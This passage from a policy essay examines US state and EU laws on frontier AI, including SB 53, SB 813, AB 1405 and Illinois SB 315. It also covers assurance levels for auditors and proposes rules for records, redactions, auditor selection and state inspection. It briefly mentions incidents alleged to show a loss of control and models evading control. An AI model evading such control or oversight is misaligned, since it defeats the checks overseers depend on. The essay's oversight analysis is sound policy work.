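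Courts may also force developers to give access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can refuse an assessor's request for documents outside the agreed scope, but a judge can order it to produce any that are relevant to the case.

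## Disclosure and verification rules for AI evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic can end their agreements with evaluators whenever they want. Laws are harder to get out of, and California, New York and Illinois have each passed one for the largest AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California and New York rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves. Illinois also requires an outside audit.

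### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It is a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which would take 10,000 chips nearly four months if each did a million billion operations a second. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

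These developers must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they set danger thresholds, test models against them, apply safeguards and respond to incidents. *California SB 53* (2025), available in full from AGORA, gives them 30 days to publish any material change, with a justification. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as chemical or biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

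A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

This rule has a large gap, because the law requires only summaries. A developer that leaves the number of attempts out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it doesn't have to justify the omission or keep an unredacted version. OpenAI's passage on the 41 debugging tasks would probably satisfy SB 53. A test of AI research ability may not even concern a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

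SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Reporting only the lowest of five scores could well be misleading, but the state would have to find out about the other four runs, and the law doesn't require the developer to keep records of them.

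Only California's Attorney General can sue for a violation of SB 53, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the law's "large" category. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents. If the state proved one violation of SB 53 for each, the fines could reach $80 million.

### California's rules for auditors

Two more California bills became law on 9 September 2026, and both concern auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organisations accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must also describe and justify redactions in their own annual reports.

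SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney's office called a landmark in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, expressly does not require developers to hire an auditing organisation. An earlier draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave them a strong reason to do so. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. In the final version, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Dropping the presumption removed an incentive to get audited, but it also prevented developers from buying legal protection with a weak audit.

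AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the rule on changing jobs became weaker. An early draft barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating the day after it ends.

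### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Most of its wording matches SB 53, but it adds a yearly audit. The fines in the table come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Duty of a large developer | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
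| Publish | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | The same, with summaries in machine-readable form, plus a redacted audit report |
| Keep | Redacted information, for 5 years | The same, plus the full audit report until 5 years after the model is withdrawn |
| Show to the state | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every 3 months; critical incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; the redacted audit report; critical incidents within 72 hours |
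| Have audited | Nothing | Compliance with the framework and disclosure rules |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

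How much the audit reveals will depend on how auditors interpret their task. They have to check compliance with the ban on misleading statements, among other rules, so an ambitious auditor could ask for the transcripts behind a published score. But an auditor could also produce the report the law requires by confirming only that the framework and summaries exist and cover the required topics, then stating that the developer had "substantially complied".

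### New York, Washington and Brussels

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the amended Act follows the same template as the other two states' laws. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit.

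SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a bill such as the FRONTIER Act might replace California's rules with stronger or weaker ones. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits. The White House accord that OpenAI signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no fine.

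The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that these companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires them to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe €300 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million fine.

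### What the frameworks promise

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, so how much this rule constrains the company depends on what the framework commits it to. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published scores for twelve companies' frameworks, based on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54 percent overall.

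The frameworks were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. In many, the company wrote that it "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without saying who would decide. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the role of internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

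These percentages rate the companies' documents, not their safety. A cautious company can score lower than a reckless one if its document is worse, and the scores depend on subjective judgements about what counts as a commitment. Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, was also the lead author of the risk management scheme that supplied their criteria. A different scheme might have changed the ranking, but "may consider" is unlikely to be a legally enforceable promise under any scheme.

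SB 53 may encourage companies to write vague frameworks. Suppose one company's framework promises that an outside evaluator will repeat every biology test within 60 days, and another's promises to use outside evaluators "as appropriate". If neither company has the tests repeated within 60 days, only the first has clearly broken its framework and risks a fine. A law that set a few specific duties itself would remove this advantage of vagueness.

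### Levels of assurance

The word "audited" is also too vague, since it could describe three weeks of sending prompts to a model or several years inside the company. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | When feasible |
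|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Querying several versions of one system for a few weeks or months; some internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months of work with some model internals, samples of logs and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
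| AAL-3 | Several years of access to all models, training data and major decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, including surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | That nobody has a wholly new method of evasion or can break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

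The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels are little more than guesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, but the recommendation is modest compared with the higher levels the paper describes.

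OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent on the debugging test. An AAL-1 auditor would run other tests through the model's interface and accept the score on OpenAI's word. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and examine some of the logs, which could reveal that someone had picked the score from several runs. If a company hid the other runs deliberately, finding them would probably require an AAL-3 auditor.

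A published claim could include its audit level in a short note, such as "below the High threshold (AAL-1; debugging score not checked)". To see why the level matters, suppose that 10 of 100 claims are wrong, eight by mistake and two through deception. An AAL-1 audit catches two of the mistakes, an AAL-2 audit catches six, and an AAL-3 audit catches seven and one of the deceptions. These catch rates are invented, but their order follows from the greater access auditors have at each higher level.

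| Level | Claims that pass | Wrong claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 98 | 8 (8.2%) |
| AAL-2 | 94 | 4 (4.3%) |
| AAL-3 | 92 | 2 (2.2%) |

If all these claims were labeled only "audited", readers would not know whether to expect an error in one of every 12 or one of every 46.

Giving a whole investigation a single level can still mislead, because investigations don't always fit one level. The Hugging Face investigators read records that an AAL-1 auditor would never see, but they couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI set their questions. Each claim should therefore have its own level. Claims that a model is safe also need a higher level than warnings that it is dangerous, because dropping a precaution requires more trust than taking one.

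The state laws and the assurance levels leave open what every developer should have to do. Five rules are worth considering, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### Keep the full record of every reported evaluation

A developer that publishes a score should keep the transcripts, grades, harness and model version behind it, and a list of every run of that test on that model, including the ones it discarded. Without these records, nobody can regrade the test or look for discarded runs. The developer has all of them on the day of the test, when keeping them takes the least effort. If it deletes them, an outsider can't tell whether it was careless or hiding something. Keeping them for five years would match SB 53's rule for redacted information.

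Storage is not a serious obstacle. A transcript of two million tokens, at about four characters each, takes 8 megabytes, so a million such transcripts would fit on one large hard drive. Keeping a working copy of an old model and its test environment is harder, but the developer would need to keep only the versions for which it reported results.

The archive could leak during the five years it is kept, though, and it might hold a model's best attempts at planning a biological attack. But the developer already has to guard the model's weights, which could produce the same text again, and it can keep the most dangerous transcripts encrypted and offline. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each file would let a checker confirm later that nobody had altered the file.

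If a rule makes every test leave a permanent record that a court can demand, lawyers may advise staff not to run tests that could embarrass the company. That would be worse for the public than running the tests without keeping records. The best protection is to require certain tests by law, so that skipping one is itself a violation. SB 53 doesn't do this, because it lets each company choose its tests in its own framework. Without such a requirement, some awkward tests might disappear, but the rule would probably still do more good than harm, since companies have their own reasons to find out what their models can do.

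### Describe and justify each redaction

Readers who don't know that something is missing from a document will trust it too much. Publishers can usually say what kind of information is missing without revealing it, and SB 53 and the Illinois law already require this.

The rule could easily become a formality, because a company could label every gap a trade secret and few readers would be able to challenge it. Occasionally, even describing what was removed is dangerous. An attacker who read that the company had removed "the step at which the model corrected a published method" would learn that the published method contains a mistake.

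The second problem is rare, and SB 53 deals with it by letting developers describe a redaction only as far as safety allows. To make the first problem less likely, the rule should require developers to state what kind of information each redaction removes, which harm its release would cause, and whether the conclusion depends on it. A useful note might read, "We removed the names of two software products because their makers have not yet fixed the flaws; the score does not depend on them." A developer would find it much harder to write a convincing note for redacting the time limit on a debugging test.

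The rule also has to cover omissions, or developers will write shorter summaries. The law could list the few facts that every reported score needs, such as the model version, the number of attempts, the limits on time and computing, the pass rule and the threshold. A developer that left one out would have to treat the omission as a redaction and explain it. A list this short would take minutes to fill in.

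### Let evaluators say what they could not check

When an evaluator reports no problems, readers tend to assume that it checked everything that mattered. The evaluator knows what it didn't check, and can nearly always say so without revealing secrets. For example, "We asked for the list of discarded runs and did not receive it" reveals nothing about how a model works.

Companies can reasonably fear that such statements will sound like accusations. Any audit leaves thousands of things unchecked, and an evaluator with a grudge could list the twenty that look worst. A company that gave generous access might then look more secretive than one that gave none, and decide to give less next time. Evaluators might also protect themselves with ten pages of standard caveats that readers would skip.

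These dangers justify limiting the statement, but not banning it. An evaluator should list only gaps that could change its conclusion and say how, and the company should be able to add a sentence giving its reason. The terms that Apollo and Transluce have with OpenAI already come close to this. The Illinois law requires auditors to describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, but the clause on the report doesn't require them to say what they requested and were refused, which one more line would fix.

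*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and it cites two accounting standards in support. But under one of them, the international standard ISA 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. An auditor gives an adverse opinion only with evidence that the accounts are materially wrong. The accounting rule is the better model, because the auditor in effect calls the claim unverified and lets readers decide how suspicious the refusal is.

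### Let someone other than the developer choose or pay

Suppose ten evaluators are available to check a developer's claims. Eight of them catch 80 percent of misleading claims, and the other two are lenient and catch 30 percent. If an independent body picks the evaluator at random, a misleading claim has a 70 percent chance of being caught. If the developer picks, knows which evaluators are lenient, and wants to hide a misleading claim, the chance drops to 30 percent.

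An evaluator's independence depends more on who chooses it than on who pays it, because an evaluator chosen by the developer wants to be chosen again, even if a public fund pays the bill. SB 813 and the Illinois law both sensibly ban fees that depend on the result, but the Illinois law leaves the choice with the developer, and SB 813 does not set up any body to assign auditors.

The objections to this rule are stronger than those to the previous three. Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and a company has good reason to object to giving its secrets to an outsider with poor computer security. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 partly because AI auditing lacked objective standards. According to Citizen Portal, she warned that a register without them would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". A government that assigned auditors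 might also favour its friends or harass a company it disliked.

Delay is another problem. GPT-6.2 followed GPT-6 Astra by eleven weeks, so a four-month AAL-2 audit of Astra would have ended after its successor's release, and waiting for someone to appoint the auditor would have delayed it further. Holding back each model until its audit was complete would also delay its benefits, including its help in finding and fixing software flaws.

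A lottery would answer some of these objections. The state would keep a list of evaluators that met published standards of skill and security, and the developer could strike out any with a conflict of interest. The state would then pick at random from the rest, so no official could steer the choice. California's criteria are due in 2028, a year before its register, which partly answers Bennett's objection. Developers need not delay releases for the audit, as long as they label their claims as unverified until it is done. Much of an auditor's work, such as learning how the company runs its tests, would also carry over from one model to the next.

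The cost looks manageable for companies of this size. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), California's Government Operations Agency expected a register of auditors to cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier draft of the bill. If ten developers split the $10 million and each also paid $1 million for an audit, each would spend $2 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. It would be a heavy burden on a start-up, so the revenue threshold should stay.

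The remaining objection is that good evaluators are scarce. If only three organisations can run a certain test, choosing among them by lottery achieves little, and including a fourth that can't run it would be worse than letting the developer choose. For now, the lottery rule makes most sense for work that many firms can do, such as checking records and regrading transcripts. Developers could still choose specialists for the rest, provided they disclose how they chose them and what they paid them.

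### Give an authority the unredacted evidence

A reader can see that a developer has redacted a passage but can't judge whether the reason was honest. Evaluators can judge this, but they depend on the developer for access. A public authority is better placed to check because it doesn't need the developer's permission and can impose penalties.

The Illinois law does not go this far. The developer sends the state a redacted audit report, and may redact the report even when officials ask to see it. The law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one. California receives summaries. Officials in both states might obtain the originals through a lawsuit, but they would first need a reason to sue.

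Developers can object that governments leak, and that each extra copy of the most dangerous transcripts adds to the risk. Governments might also misuse what they learn, since they buy AI systems and their armed forces want to know how to break into computers. A small agency that receives a million transcripts might not read any of them.

The authority can do without copies, however, if it has the right to inspect the originals on the developer's premises or in a secure enclave, and to choose which ones to see. If a developer had wrongly graded 5 percent of the runs behind a score, an inspector who read 60 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. Several governments could accept the findings of one inspector instead of each sending their own. An inspection would expose a few dozen transcripts to a few people, a risk that seems worth taking for claims about catastrophic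 harm. Political misuse would remain a danger, which is a reason to limit inspectors to checking published claims and to let developers appeal to a court.

To keep the inspections from becoming a formality, the authority should have to inspect a fixed share of claims each year and publish how many it checked, how many failed and how many redactions it found unjustified. The share could be fairly small. If inspectors examined one claim in five at random, a developer that published ten misleading claims would have an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them inspected.
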